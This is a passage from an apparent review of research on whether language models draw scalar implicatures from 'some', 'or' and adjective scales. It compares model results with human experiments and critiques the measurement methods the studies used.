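In their second experiment, Cho and Kim put a question before each sentence, either "Should all information be secret?" or "Should any information be secret?" After the "all" question, the answer "Some information should be secret" conveys that not all of it should be, but after the "any" question it needn't convey this. They took the questions from a 2018 study by Yang and colleagues, who found that people rate the answer lower and spend more effort on it after the "all" question. Cho and Kim used surprisal, −log₂ *P*, as a counterpart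 to effort. Surprisal rises as the probability *P* of what comes next falls.

For BERT, *P* was the probability that the answer was the sentence following the question, which BERT had been trained to predict. Median surprisal was 0.00045 after "all" and 0.00041 after "any", both equivalent to a probability of about 99.97 percent, and the difference was not significant. Cho and Kim concluded that BERT strengthens "some" by default, as in Levinson's theory. But BERT had learned the task partly from pairs of unrelated sentences, so an answer that repeats most of the question's words is an easy case. With probabilities so close to the maximum, the measure could hardly show an effect of context.

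GPT-2's medians were 6.33 and 6.09, a significant difference, which Cho and Kim read as the extra difficulty of working out an implicature from context. However, they fed the question and the answer into GPT-2 together and took the probability of the next token (a word or part of a word) after both. That is the probability of what follows the answer. The surprisal of the answer itself would be the sum

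−Σ log₂ *P*(*wᵢ* | question, *w*₁ … *wᵢ*₋₁)

over its tokens *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on. Even this sum would measure only how expected the answer was. A model might find "some" unexpected after "all" without inferring anything from it. Comparing the probability of "but not all of it" after each exchange would come closer to the reading, and until someone does that the results support neither Levinson's theory for BERT nor relevance theory for GPT-2.

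Researchers call such readings of probabilities direct measurement, and they call asking the model a question about the sentence metalinguistic measurement. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods for scalar inferences in general. Kang (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, used a better direct measure than Cho and Kim's, comparing the surprisal of the intended interpretation with that of its rival. This measure agreed less well with people than models' answers to questions did. But Kang computed surprisal with two older models, GPT-Neo-1.3B and RoBERTa-large, and put the questions to GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the difference may come from the models rather than the method. The prompt for the newer models also explained what an implicature is, so it is a poor test of whether they would adjust their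 reading on their own.

### What the speaker has checked

The teacher who has marked only half the papers can't convey that not all of the students passed. *Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013) tested whether ordinary listeners take this into account. It told participants about Laura, whose company receives letters that almost always have checks inside. Three letters have arrived today. Laura says on the phone how many of them she has looked at, and adds, "Some of the letters have checks inside." Participants divided $100 among the possible answers (zero, one, two or three letters with checks) according to how likely they thought each was.

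For a simplified calculation of the expected pattern, suppose each letter contains a check with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and Laura always makes the strongest statement she knows to be true.

- If she has opened all three, "some" means that she found one or two checks. Two has probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243 and one has 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.027, so two is nine times as likely.
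- If she has opened two, "some" means that at least one of them held a check, which has probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. All three then have checks with probability 0.9³ / 0.99, or about 0.74.
- If she has opened one, "some" means only that this letter held a check. The other two both have checks with probability 0.9² = 0.81.

| Letters opened | One check | Two checks | Three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
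| 1 | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 2 | 2% | 25% | 74% |
| 3 | 10% | 90% | 0% |

The percentages are rounded. The rational speech-act theory, which Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested, assumes that speakers' word choices are only approximately optimal, so Laura might occasionally say "some" even when she knows that all three letters have checks.

People's bets moved in the predicted direction. When Laura had opened every letter, they bet consistently on two. That preference was considerably weaker when she had opened only one or two. With one opened letter, they spread their money fairly evenly over one, two and three, leaning slightly towards three. This spread is flatter than the calculation implies. One reason may be that "some of the letters" is a strange thing to say after opening a single envelope. If the phrase requires at least two, as Noveck and Sperber take it to, Laura couldn't know it was true.

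Participants also bet on whether Laura knew exactly how many letters had checks, and the main analysis left out trials where that bet was $70 or less. The result therefore describes listeners who had noticed what Laura knew, and a fair test of a model should also ask it whether she knew the exact number.

In *Does GPT-3 read between the lines?*, Trott tested whether the model takes the speaker's knowledge into account. He gave the letters story to GPT-3, a larger successor to GPT-2, and varied both the number of letters Laura had opened and whether she said "some", "all" or "none". He collected one answer for each of the nine versions, with GPT-3 set to always produce its most probable text. Before Laura said anything about checks, GPT-3 answered that all three letters had them. After she said "some", it answered that two did, whether she had opened one, two or three. The word "some" therefore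 changed GPT-3's answer, but the number of letters Laura had opened did not.

A possible explanation is that GPT-3 couldn't work out what Laura knew. Trott tested this by removing her final sentence and asking whether she knew exactly how many letters had checks. GPT-3 answered correctly in all three cases, saying "yes" only when she had opened every letter. With the final sentence restored, it made mistakes, saying "yes" in only two of the nine versions. Laura said "all" in both, but in one of them she had opened just two letters.

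Listeners can reasonably infer what a speaker knows from what the speaker says. The online text *Modeling pragmatic inference* extends Goodman and Stuhlmüller's account to cover this inference. Someone who says "all" or "none" has presumably looked, but GPT-3 didn't draw that conclusion from "none", even when Laura had opened every letter.

For "some", GPT-3 gave conflicting answers: that two letters had checks, which rules out "all", and that Laura did not know how many had them. In Grice's derivation, "some" implies "not all" only if the speaker knows the facts, so a listener reasoning this way would drop "not all" on learning that Laura had opened one letter. If "some but not all" were instead the stored meaning of "some", the answer would be the same whatever Laura knew. Trott also considers this explanation, but stresses that he tried only one story and one prompt. His method could also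 have missed a partial adjustment. People expressed their uncertainty by moving money between answers, but GPT-3 returned only one number, and "two" may have remained the most probable answer by a smaller margin.

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (2026) removed the utterance from its some/all items, and Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still gave the expected "not all" answer to every one. Without the utterance, the models can't have reached those answers by reasoning about the speaker's choice of words.

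Newer models don't all behave alike. Kou and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios in which a speaker uses "some" after checking either every object or only part of them. A panel of at least five annotators with doctoral-level training discussed 24 of these, split evenly between the two kinds. They agreed that "some" was misleading whenever the speaker had checked everything and fine whenever the speaker had not. The study measures how much more often each model strengthens "some" when the speaker is fully informed than when the speaker is partly informed.

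With thinking, the gap in Qwen3-32B was 4.2 points, and the Qwen3 models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models generally showed almost no gap. These results fit a habit of reading "some" the same way whatever the speaker knows, though not necessarily as "not all". With thinking, Qwen3-32B gave the strengthened answer to only about 15 percent of the IMPPRES items with "some", because longer reasoning makes it more literal. If it was as literal in these scenarios, it rarely had a "not all" reading to drop when the speaker was poorly informed.

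In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the gap was 84.0 points at the low setting for reasoning effort. To produce a gap that size, the model must strengthen "some" at least 84 percent of the time for informed speakers and at most 16 percent of the time for the others. No fixed meaning of "some", literal or strengthened, could produce this. The model might still use something simpler than Grice's reasoning, such as an association between thorough checking and "not all", but it must combine the word with the speaker's situation. So it is false that language models in general ignore what the speaker knows, even if this is true of GPT-3 and most of the models that Kou's team tested.

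At high effort, the gap in gpt-oss-120b fell to 62.5 points. If models needed extra processing to use the speaker's knowledge, more reasoning should have widened the gap. Kou and colleagues take the fall as support for their alternative, that models begin with the strengthened reading and cancel it as they reason, though they note that only one model's results support it. We can't tell from the gap alone whether the model became more literal about informed speakers or began to strengthen for uninformed ones. The low-effort result also isn't necessarily closer to how people behave. The panel's judgments separated the two kinds of speaker perfectly, but they were the agreed verdicts of trained annotators, and Laura's ordinary listeners spread their bets across the possible answers.

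## "Or": exclusive, inclusive and free-choice readings

People often say "Ann or Ben passed" because they don't know which of the two did. Hearers usually infer as much, and linguists distinguish this inference from three others that "or" can produce:

| Inference | Example | What hearers tend to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | Ann or Ben passed. | They did not both pass. |
| Ignorance | This box contains a blue ball or a yellow ball. | The speaker does not know which. |
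| Distributive | Every box contains a blue ball or a yellow ball. | Some box contains a blue ball, and some box contains a yellow one. |
| Free choice | You may have cake or fruit. | You may have cake, and you may have fruit. |

One sentence can have several of these readings at once. Readers commonly take "You may have cake or fruit" to permit each option (free choice) and to rule out taking both (exclusivity).

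### Which ones Grice's reasoning explains

For "Ann or Ben passed", exclusivity follows from the derivation already given for "some", with "Ann and Ben passed" as the stronger statement. Ignorance follows if the hearer also considers "Ann passed" (A) and "Ben passed" (B), which are each stronger than the sentence with "or". Write K for "the speaker is certain that". The speaker asserted the sentence, so K(A ∨ B). She avoided asserting A or B alone, so ¬KA and ¬KB. The hearer can't also conclude that both failed, because then the sentence would be false. But the speaker must consider it possible that Ben passed. If she were certain that he had failed, K(A ∨ B) would make her certain that Ann had passed, which contradicts ¬KA. The same argument works for Ann.

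Exclusivity and ignorance together require the speaker to have unusual knowledge. The speaker must know that only one of the two students passed but not which one, like a teacher who remembers a single pass but not the student's name.

The distributive inference has the same two steps. The speaker avoided "Every box contains a blue ball", so some box has no blue ball, and that box must contain a yellow one. The same reasoning with the colours swapped shows that some box contains a blue ball.

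Free-choice readings are harder to explain. In standard logic, "You may have cake or fruit" is equivalent to "You may have cake or you may have fruit", which requires only one permitted option. Of the four ways to permit or forbid the two, the literal reading is true in three, and the free-choice reading is true only in the one where both are permitted. Grice's reasoning does not explain this difference. The stronger statements are "You may have cake" and "You may have fruit", and denying both would contradict the sentence. At most, the hearer could conclude that the speaker doesn't know which is allowed, and the sentence would then not offer a choice.

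Danny Fox proposed in 2007 that strengthening applies twice. Once strengthened, "You may have cake" means that cake is allowed and fruit is not, and "You may have fruit" means the reverse. If the speaker avoided both statements because they are false, then either both options are allowed or neither is, and "You may have cake or fruit" excludes "neither". Maria Aloni's 2022 account proposes, roughly, that people interpreting "or" expect each option to be a real possibility, which requires no comparison between statements. Free choice resembles an implicature in that it disappears under negation, so "You may not have cake or fruit" forbids both. Linguists have not agreed on an explanation, and some also doubt that ignorance and distributive inferences are implicatures.

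### How often people exclude "both"

Testing whether people read "or" as exclusive requires a case where both options are true. But if the speaker can see that Ann and Ben have both passed, "Ann or Ben passed" is an odd remark whatever "or" means. In *Do Languages Have Exclusive Disjunctions?*, Nicolae, Petrenco and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by making the speaker guess. They recruited 564 native speakers of English, French, Romanian, Russian and Greek. In one item, Henry learns that Amelia is going to a birthday party and guesses, "She will bring a bouquet or balloons." A picture then shows her with both, and the participant says whether the guess was right, with "no" counted as the exclusive reading.

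Rejection rates for the plain words for "or" ranged from 20 percent in Romanian to 54 percent in Greek. Constructions like "either ... or", which put a word before each option, were mostly rejected 60 to 75 percent of the time, including some, such as the French *soit ... soit*, that linguists had described as always exclusive. About 80 percent of participants gave the same answer to all three critical items. With the plain words, 54 percent accepted every guess and 25 percent rejected every one. A rejection rate of 40 percent therefore mostly reflects a split between people who read the word differently.

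The rate of exclusive readings also depends on more than the words themselves. In a similar experiment by Bleotu, Ivan and colleagues, a puppet made guesses such as that the hen had pushed the bus or the plane. Romanian adults mostly read even the plain *sau* as exclusive, although Nicolae's team had found a rate of only 20 percent for it.

Jasbi, Waldon and Degen (2019), in *Linking Hypothesis and Number of Response Options Modulate Inferred Scalar Implicature Rate*, varied only the answer options. A blindfolded character, Bob, guessed, "There is a cat or a dog on the card," when the card showed both. When the options were "wrong" and "right", people chose "wrong" 38 percent of the time. When a different group could also choose "neither", 23 percent of answers were "wrong" and 11 percent were "neither", so the rate of exclusive readings is 23 or 34 percent, depending on whether "neither"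 counts as one. In the two-option version, only 14 percent of answers were "wrong" when Bob guessed just "There is a cat" for such a card, so the incompleteness of the guess doesn't fully explain why people rejected "or".

Context also affects how people read "or". In Zondervan's stories about the crab and the starfish, people rejected "or" less often when the question made "both" irrelevant. Nicolae and colleagues suggest that "either ... or" makes exclusive readings more common in a related way, because speakers tend to stress both options and so hint that it matters whether both are true. They have not tested this explanation.

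The best evidence for ordinary conversation comes from Li and colleagues, who asked people to compare sentences from telephone conversations with versions ending in "but not both". The ratings of a single sentence often formed two clusters, one for the exclusive reading and one for the inclusive reading. Features such as "either" and negation explained only about 7 percent of the variation in ratings, considerably less than similar features had explained for "some". Degen reports substantial variation between sentences for both words.

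In truth-judgment tasks, people reject underinformative sentences with "some" at widely varying rates, from 34 percent in the experiment by Geurts and Pouscoulous to about 60 percent for category sentences like "Some elephants are mammals". The 38 percent for Bob's guesses with "or" is near the lower end of that range. But these experiments did not test both words in the same task, so the figures don't show which word people strengthen more often.

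### The mystery-box experiments

*Experimental Pragmatics with Machines* (Tsvilodub, Marty and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on three sets of experiments originally run with people, covering ignorance, distributive and free-choice inferences. Three of the five authors had worked on the original experiments. Participants saw three open boxes and a closed "mystery box", and knew that the mystery box's contents matched those of one of the open boxes. A child who also knew this rule said something about the boxes, and the participant judged the remark "good" or "bad".

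In the experiments from a 2023 study by Paul Marty and colleagues, every open box in the critical trials contained a yellow ball and none contained a blue one. The mystery box therefore had to contain yellow and could not contain blue. Each of these remarks is literally true in that situation, but the usual inference from it is false:

| Inference | Remark | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | It is possible that the mystery box contains either a blue ball or a yellow ball. | Blue is possible. |
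| Distributive | It is certain that the mystery box contains either a blue ball or a yellow ball. | Blue is possible. |
| Ignorance | The mystery box contains a blue ball or a yellow ball. | The speaker considers blue possible. |
| Ordinary scalar implicature | It is possible that the mystery box contains a yellow ball. | Yellow is not certain. |

A "bad" judgment indicates that the participant drew the inference. People drew all three "or" inferences more readily than the ordinary implicature from "possible" to "not certain". This difference is a problem for accounts that derive all four inferences in the same way.

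Degano and colleagues then added a blue ball to one of the open boxes. The child still knew that the mystery box contained a yellow ball, but blue was now possible too. People accepted "The mystery box contains a blue ball or a yellow ball" more often than when there was no blue ball anywhere. They could evidently infer that each colour was possible without inferring that the speaker was uncertain about each. The traditional account, as set out above, derives possibility from uncertainty, so this result counts against it. The result doesn't count against every implicature account, because Moshe Bar-Lev and Fox published a revised version in 2020 that, like Aloni's account, allows the possibility inference without the uncertainty inference. Another team, again including Marty, found the same pattern for distributive inferences with "every" and "must".

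To test language models, the researchers described the boxes in words and added the instructions, the rule and the practice trials with their correct answers. The prompt ended with "I would judge this utterance as". For each of the two possible answers, consisting of tokens *t*₁ to *tₙ*, they calculated the average log-probability

(1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*tᵢ* | prompt, *t*₁ … *tᵢ*₋₁)

and took the answer with the higher value as the model's judgment. They tested sixteen models: GPT-3.5, six versions of Meta's Llama 2, four models from the French company Mistral, three sizes of Pythia, Phi-2 and Falcon-7B. Only the five with the best scores on the control questions went on to the critical ones. The upper part of the table gives accuracy on the controls. The lower part gives *R*², the share of the variation in people's acceptance rates that a model's acceptance rates account for.

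| | People | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-70B | Mixtral-Instruct | Mixtral | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls, four-remark experiments | 89% | 94% | 69% | 74% | 65% | 54% |
| Controls, ignorance experiments | 95% | 72% | 90% | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Controls, "every" and "must" | 94% | 76% | 86% | 71% | 82% | 75% |
| *R*², free choice | | 0.53 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| *R*², distributive ("certain") | | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
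| *R*², ignorance | | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| *R*², ordinary implicature | | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| *R*², overall (adjusted) | | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The original experimenters excluded people who scored below 70 percent on the controls in the four-remark experiments or below 80 percent in the others. No model would have passed all three thresholds, so even the best did not handle the task reliably.

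The *R*² values also overstate how closely the models match people on the critical sentences, because they include the control sentences. Suppose people accept the true control every time, the false control never and the critical sentence 30 percent of the time. A model that accepts them 100, 0 and 50 percent of the time would have an *R*² of 0.95, even though it accepts the critical sentence 20 points more often than people do. The overall values are uncertain too, with 95 percent intervals of 0.60 to 0.92 for GPT-3.5 and −0.04 to 0.86 for Mixtral.

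Tsvilodub and colleagues report that Llama-2-70B and Mixtral-Instruct robustly drew the three "or" inferences but not the ordinary implicature, a pattern similar to that of humans. The other models were inconsistent. For free choice, Llama-2-70B's *R*² of 0 makes its result less convincing. A model could produce both results without drawing any inference if it answered "bad" to nearly every free-choice remark, including the true controls, so the evidence from Mixtral-Instruct is stronger.

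Like people, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-70B and the two Mixtral models accepted the plain "or" sentence more often when blue was possible, though the difference was smaller in the base version of Mixtral. Mistral-Instruct accepted it in both situations. With "every", all five models showed the corresponding difference, but with "must" GPT-3.5 and Mistral-Instruct did not. The researchers advise caution about using such results to decide between linguistic theories.

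These results don't measure how readily people or models read "or" as "not both", because the ordinary implicature that was weak in the comparison runs from "possible" to "not certain". The "not both" reading may still have affected some judgments. When one open box held a yellow and a blue ball, the mystery box might have held both, so anyone who read "or" as "not both" had a reason to call the remark bad.

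### Exclusive "or" in recent models

Kou and colleagues ran the largest recent test, on 40 open models and seven closed ones. They took the "or" items from IMPPRES and asked whether one would conclude that the speaker believes "not both". If a model gives this exclusive reading less often when it thinks, the size of the fall is the minimum rate at which it gave that reading without thinking. Qwen3-4B's rate fell by 61.6 percentage points, so it must have given the exclusive reading in at least 61.6 percent of its answers without thinking. The minimum for Qwen3-32B is 46.5 percent. GPT-5's rate fell by only 18.8 points between its lowest and highest settings, so its rate at the lowest setting could be anywhere from 18.8 to 100 percent.

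At least some of these models exclude "both" without training on sentence pairs for that purpose, whereas BERT treated "or" and "and" as synonyms on the same items. It is less clear whether they do so as often as people, because nobody has published human answers to these questions about windows and closets, and a question about the speaker's belief probably prompts the inference more than a truth judgment does. Li and colleagues also object that IMPPRES treats "or" as if it always conveyed "not both", which their telephone sentences contradict.

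### Free choice in recent models

Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 29 models whether one can infer "John might clean his room and John might go to the lecture" from each of two premises:

- John might clean his room or go to the lecture.
- John might clean his room or he might go to the lecture.

Many models accepted the inference from the sentence with one "might" and rejected it from the sentence with two, a combination some linguists defend. But most of the models also agreed that the two premises are equivalent, which is inconsistent with treating them differently, because equivalent premises have the same consequences. Holliday's team compared the models with judgments from the linguistic literature, not with experimental participants, so it isn't clear how many ordinary speakers would be inconsistent in the same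 way.

The most informative recent results come from *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models whether one statement follows from another, with "yes", "no" and "undetermined" as the options. Gemini 3 Flash wrote most of the problems, and annotators trained in logic selected 20 for each pattern. The team tested four reasoning models, which produce a long trace before answering, and three ordinary models, with or without an instruction to reason step by step. The table gives the percentage of answers that match what the researchers take to be the everyday judgment.

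| Inference | Everyday answer | Reasoning models | Ordinary models, step by step | Ordinary models, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You may have cake or fruit. → You may have cake. | yes | 36.3 | 80.0 | 95.0 |
| It might be raining or snowing. → It might be raining. | yes | 58.8 | 96.7 | 100.0 |
| You may take the train. → You may also not take the train. | yes | 16.3 | 38.3 | 53.3 |
| It might be raining. → It might not be raining. | yes | 2.5 | 41.7 | 61.7 |
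| It must be raining or snowing. → It must be raining. | no | 100.0 | 90.0 | 63.3 |

The top two rows show results for free choice, and the next two show results for ordinary scalar implicatures with the same words. In every column the models accepted free choice more often than the matching implicature, as people did in the mystery-box experiments. This is better evidence for the difference than the 2024 results, because the difference appears with both "may" and "might" and in two kinds of model.

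The last row is a reason for caution about the 95 and 100 percent. A model could accept free choice by dropping half of any phrase with "or", but it would then also infer "It must be raining" from "It must be raining or snowing". Ordinary models answering directly failed to give the expected "no" in more than a third of these cases. Some of those failures may have been "undetermined" rather than "yes", since one of the three models chose that option very often. The reasoning models made no such mistakes, so their acceptance of free choice, though less frequent, can't come from this shortcut.

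A model can also accept the inference without treating it as a matter of what the speaker meant. Given "The power outage could be due to a storm or a fallen tree", an ordinary Qwen3 model correctly accepted that the outage could be due to a storm. In its written explanation, the model presented this as a logical consequence of the list of causes, but it does not follow in standard logic.

Asking whether one statement "follows from" another also doesn't specify which of the two standards of correctness applies. Ozeki and colleagues tested this by telling the models which to use. Telling gpt-oss-120b to consider what people would naturally infer raised its everyday answers from 8.9 to 48.9 percent, and telling it to use strict formal logic lowered them to zero. Those figures pool six patterns on which logic and everyday judgment disagree, only two of which are free choice. The low scores of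 the reasoning models therefore partly reflect how they understood the question. The scores may also overstate how far the models are from people, since the researchers labeled the everyday answers themselves and no human participants judged the items.

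## Other word scales: does the inference vary as it does in people?

Most experiments on scalar implicature have used "some" or "or". To check whether these two words are typical of all scales, van Tiel, van Miltenburg and colleagues (2016) tested 43 scales in *Scalar diversity*, 32 of them pairs of adjectives. Each participant read a short remark, such as "John says: She is intelligent", and answered yes or no to the question "Would you conclude from this that, according to John, she is not brilliant?" A yes counts as the strengthened reading. In a second experiment, other participants judged fuller sentences, such as "This student is intelligent". The table gives the percentage of yes answers for eight of the scales.

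| Scale | Short sentence | Fuller sentence |
|---|---|---|
| cheap / free | 100 | 93 |
| some / all | 96 | 89 |
| possible / certain | 92 | 93 |
| warm / hot | 75 | 64 |
| good / excellent | 37 | 32 |
| believe / know | 21 | 61 |
| intelligent / brilliant | 8 | 7 |
| content / happy | 4 | 4 |

The first experiment had 24 usable participants, so 4 percent is one person. People also said yes to about 6 percent of control questions where the inference had no basis, such as whether a sleepy person is not rich. So they hardly drew the inference for the scales at the bottom of the table. The ranking of the scales was much the same in both experiments (r = 0.91). Linguists call the variation between scales "scalar diversity".

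The wording of the question could have lowered the rates for adjectives, because "not brilliant" can sound like "rather dim", so a participant might say no. Van Tiel's team thought this unlikely, partly because John has just called her intelligent. An earlier truth-judgment experiment with no negated adjectives had also found about twice as many inferences for quantifiers as for adjectives.

"Some" is therefore close to one extreme. "Or" was not among the 43 scales, but Bart Geurts surveyed ten truth-judgment experiments in 2010 and found average rates of 57 percent for "some" and 35 percent for "or". The averages come from different sets of experiments, so the gap is approximate.

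Part of the variation follows from Grice's derivation, which requires the speaker to know whether the stronger statement is true. Speakers can easily see whether someone solved some or all of the problems, but have more trouble judging whether she is intelligent or brilliant, so a speaker who says "intelligent" may just be unsure about "brilliant". Van Tiel's team found that people draw the inference more often when the two words are further apart in meaning and when the stronger word marks an endpoint, as "free" and "all" do. Westera and Boleda (2020), in *A closer look at scalar diversity using contextualized semantic similarity*, likewise found lower rates for scales whose words are more similar. Pankratz and van Tiel (2021), in *The role of relevance for scalar diversity*, counted phrases like "warm but not hot" in a very large collection of web text and found that people draw the inference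 more often for scales whose words are often contrasted in this way.

### Two models with the same average

A model's average rate reveals little about whether it shares this pattern. Take four of the scales above and two imaginary models:

| Scale | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| some / all | 96 | 50 | 90 |
| possible / certain | 92 | 50 | 85 |
| intelligent / brilliant | 8 | 50 | 15 |
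| content / happy | 4 | 50 | 10 |
| Mean | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Average distance from people | – | 44 | 6.5 |

Both models match the human mean exactly, but Model A answers as if by tossing a coin. A model that always strengthens and one that never does would each differ from people by 50 points on average. On the first two scales alone, the model that always strengthens would look nearly human, with a mean of 100 against 94 for people.

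A model's correlation with people reflects the difference between Models A and B, but it doesn't measure how often a model draws the inferences overall. If Model B drew every inference half as often, its correlation with people would stay the same. A good test needs to report both the correlation and the overall rate.

### Predicting which inferences people draw

A hearer of "The elephant is big" has reason to deny "enormous" only if "enormous" is something the speaker might have said. Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*, used language models to estimate how strongly people expect the stronger word. They put each scale into a sentence like "The elephant is big, but not enormous" and computed the surprisal of the last word:

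−log *P*(enormous | The elephant is big, but not)

The inference rate should fall as surprisal rises, so the correlation should be negative.

This is the string-based version of the measure, which depends on one exact word. But a hearer may be thinking of a concept, "very big", that "huge" or "massive" would express just as well. For the concept-based version, Hu and colleagues averaged the probabilities of a whole set *A* of candidate words. They weighted each word *a* by its similarity to the tested word *s*, measured as the cosine between the two words' vectors:

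−log [ Σ *P*(*a*) cos(*v*ₛ, *v*ₐ) / Σ cos(*v*ₛ, *v*ₐ) ], with both sums over *A*

Suppose the model gives "enormous" a probability of 0.001, "huge" 0.1 and "funny" 0.01, and their similarities to "enormous" are 1, 0.8 and 0.2. The string-based surprisal of "enormous" is about 10 bits. The average probability weighted by similarity is (0.001 + 0.08 + 0.002) / 2 = 0.0415, which gives a concept-based surprisal of about 4.6 bits. The concept-based figure is lower because "huge" is similar to "enormous" and much more probable. GPT-2 did rate "huge" as the most likely continuation of the elephant sentence.

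Hu and colleagues compared both measures with human rates from four studies, including one by Eszter Ronai and Ming Xiang (2022) and one by Nicole Gotzner and colleagues (2018). Hu's team took the probabilities for these scales from GPT-2. They also used BERT to predict Degen's ratings of "some" in telephone conversations.

| Human data | Size | String-based | Concept-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronai and Xiang | 57 scales | −0.36 | −0.40 |
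| Pankratz and van Tiel | 50 scales | not significant | −0.34 |
| Gotzner and colleagues | 67 scales | not significant | −0.42 |
| van Tiel and colleagues | 39 scales | not significant | −0.17, not significant |
| Degen ("some" only) | 1,363 sentences | −0.40 | −0.43 |

The concept-based measure did better everywhere, but a correlation of −0.42 accounts for only about 17 percent of the variation between scales. Neither measure predicted the rates in the study that established scalar diversity. Hu and colleagues point out that this study had the fewest participants and the fewest answers per item, which may have made its rates too noisy to predict.

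GPT-2 stands in for human expectations here. It was not tested on what "The elephant is big" conveys, and a model could learn which words people contrast without strengthening "big". The human rates are also an imperfect target. Hu and colleagues give the example of a movie that started at 2:30. People would readily conclude that it did not finish at 2:30, and the task would count this as an implicature from "start" to "not finish", even though people could reach that conclusion just by knowing that movies take time.

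### Knowing which word is stronger

In the IMPPRES test, BERT treated "good" and "excellent" as synonyms. Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024), in *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity*, asked whether models that do know which of two such words is stronger also match people's inferences. They tested this knowledge on three published lists of adjectives, using pairs of phrases like "good but not awesome" and "awesome but not good", of which only the first makes sense.

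The inference test used 152 adjective items from the same studies by Gotzner's team, Pankratz and van Tiel, and Ronai and Xiang. The models were asked the same yes-or-no questions as the human participants. For example, if Mary says a problem is hard, does she think it is not unsolvable? The correct answer was "yes" for the 37 items where at least half the participants had said yes.

A model that always said "no" would be right 76 percent of the time, so Lin and colleagues scored the models by macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". The F1 score for an answer combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with how often it gives that answer when it should. Always saying "no" gives an F1 of 0.86 for "no" and 0 for "yes", and so a macro-F1 of 0.43.

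| Model | Correct order of strength, three lists | Match with people's inferences (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67%, 74%, 85% | 0.70 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 68%, 62%, 87% | 0.78 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 63%, 66%, 79% | 0.82 |
| Falcon-7B | 45%, 57%, 62% | 0.46 |

Flan-T5-xxl, an 11-billion-parameter Google model trained to follow instructions, matched people best, although it was less accurate than GPT-4 about the order of the words. A simple statistical model that used only the two surprisal measures from Hu's team scored 0.71, about the same as GPT-4.

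GPT-4 answered "no" to at least 90 percent of the items, so it said "yes" at most 15 times and missed at least 22 of the 37 inferences that most people drew. When Lin and colleagues let it answer freely, it explained that "likely" does not explicitly rule out "certain", so one could not necessarily conclude that Mary thought the outcome was not certain. That answer is correct if the question is about logical entailment, which is how GPT-4 seems to have read it. Human participants evidently took "Would you conclude" as a question about what Mary meant. GPT-4's low score is therefore weak evidence that it could not draw the inference if asked what Mary meant.

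The comparison also favours the smaller models. Lin and colleagues tried three ways of turning the open models' probabilities into answers and reported the best one for each dataset, but they had no access to GPT-4's probabilities, so they used the answers it generated. Their scoring also discards most of the scalar diversity it is supposed to test, because it counts an inference that 48 percent of people draw as "no", the same as one that 4 percent draw.

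### Probabilities against answers

A model's answers to questions may differ from what its probabilities suggest. In 2023 Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy compared the two on tasks such as judging grammaticality, and found that measuring probabilities directly generally did better than asking metalinguistic questions. Ye-eun Cho's *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* extended the comparison to scalar diversity.

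Cho took 60 scales from a later study by Ronai and Xiang and had GPT-4o write 100 sentences for each, which made 6,000 items. An item consists of a sentence like "The movie is good" and two candidate interpretations, "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent". The models were Flan-T5 in its Small, Base and Large versions and Qwen2 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Cho measured their preferences in three ways:

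- **Direct:** which candidate has the higher probability as a continuation of "The movie is good".
- **One candidate at a time:** whether the model gives "Yes" a higher probability when asked if it can conclude "not excellent" than when asked if it can conclude "excellent".
- **Choice of two:** whether the model prefers "1" or "2" when it sees both candidates together.

Each of the two kinds of question had three wordings. One asked the question plainly, one first told the model it was a helpful writing assistant, and one put the candidate before the original sentence.

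In nearly every case, the models favoured "not excellent" less often on the direct measure than when asked questions. Correlations between the two methods were typically between 0.10 and 0.25, and some were near zero or negative, especially for Flan-T5 Large. Even at 0.25, one measure accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other, so a model's probabilities poorly predict which scales it strengthens when asked.

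Neither method is clearly better, because both are biased. On the direct measure, "The movie is not excellent" contains an extra word, which usually lowers a sentence's total probability, and Cho describes no correction for length. This may be why Qwen2 so rarely preferred "not excellent" on that measure. On the other measure, a continuation can be probable because people often write it next. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may well go from "good" to "excellent".

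The two-option format has a more serious problem. Qwen2 scored close to 100 percent in several conditions, but "not excellent" was always option 1, so a model that always answered "1" would get a perfect score. Swapping the options on half the trials would have exposed this. The format also has no correct option for a reader who takes "good" literally, as "at least good", because neither "excellent" nor "not excellent" follows from that meaning. Such a reader might choose "not excellent" because most good movies aren't excellent.

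If every preference for "not excellent" counts as correct, a model can score well by strengthening all scales equally, which people don't do. Cho therefore ordered the scales by "their tendency to trigger pragmatic interpretations" and fitted a line to each model's scores across them. A slope near zero means the model treated all scales alike, and Cho counted slopes between about −1 and −2 as a gradual decline. The ranges below cover the three wordings, while the direct measure has a single value per model.

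| Model | Direct | One candidate at a time | Choice of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Small | −1.52 | −0.25 to −0.39 | −1.15 to −2.05 |
| Flan-T5 Base | −1.90 | −1.40 to −2.21 | −1.49 to −2.01 |
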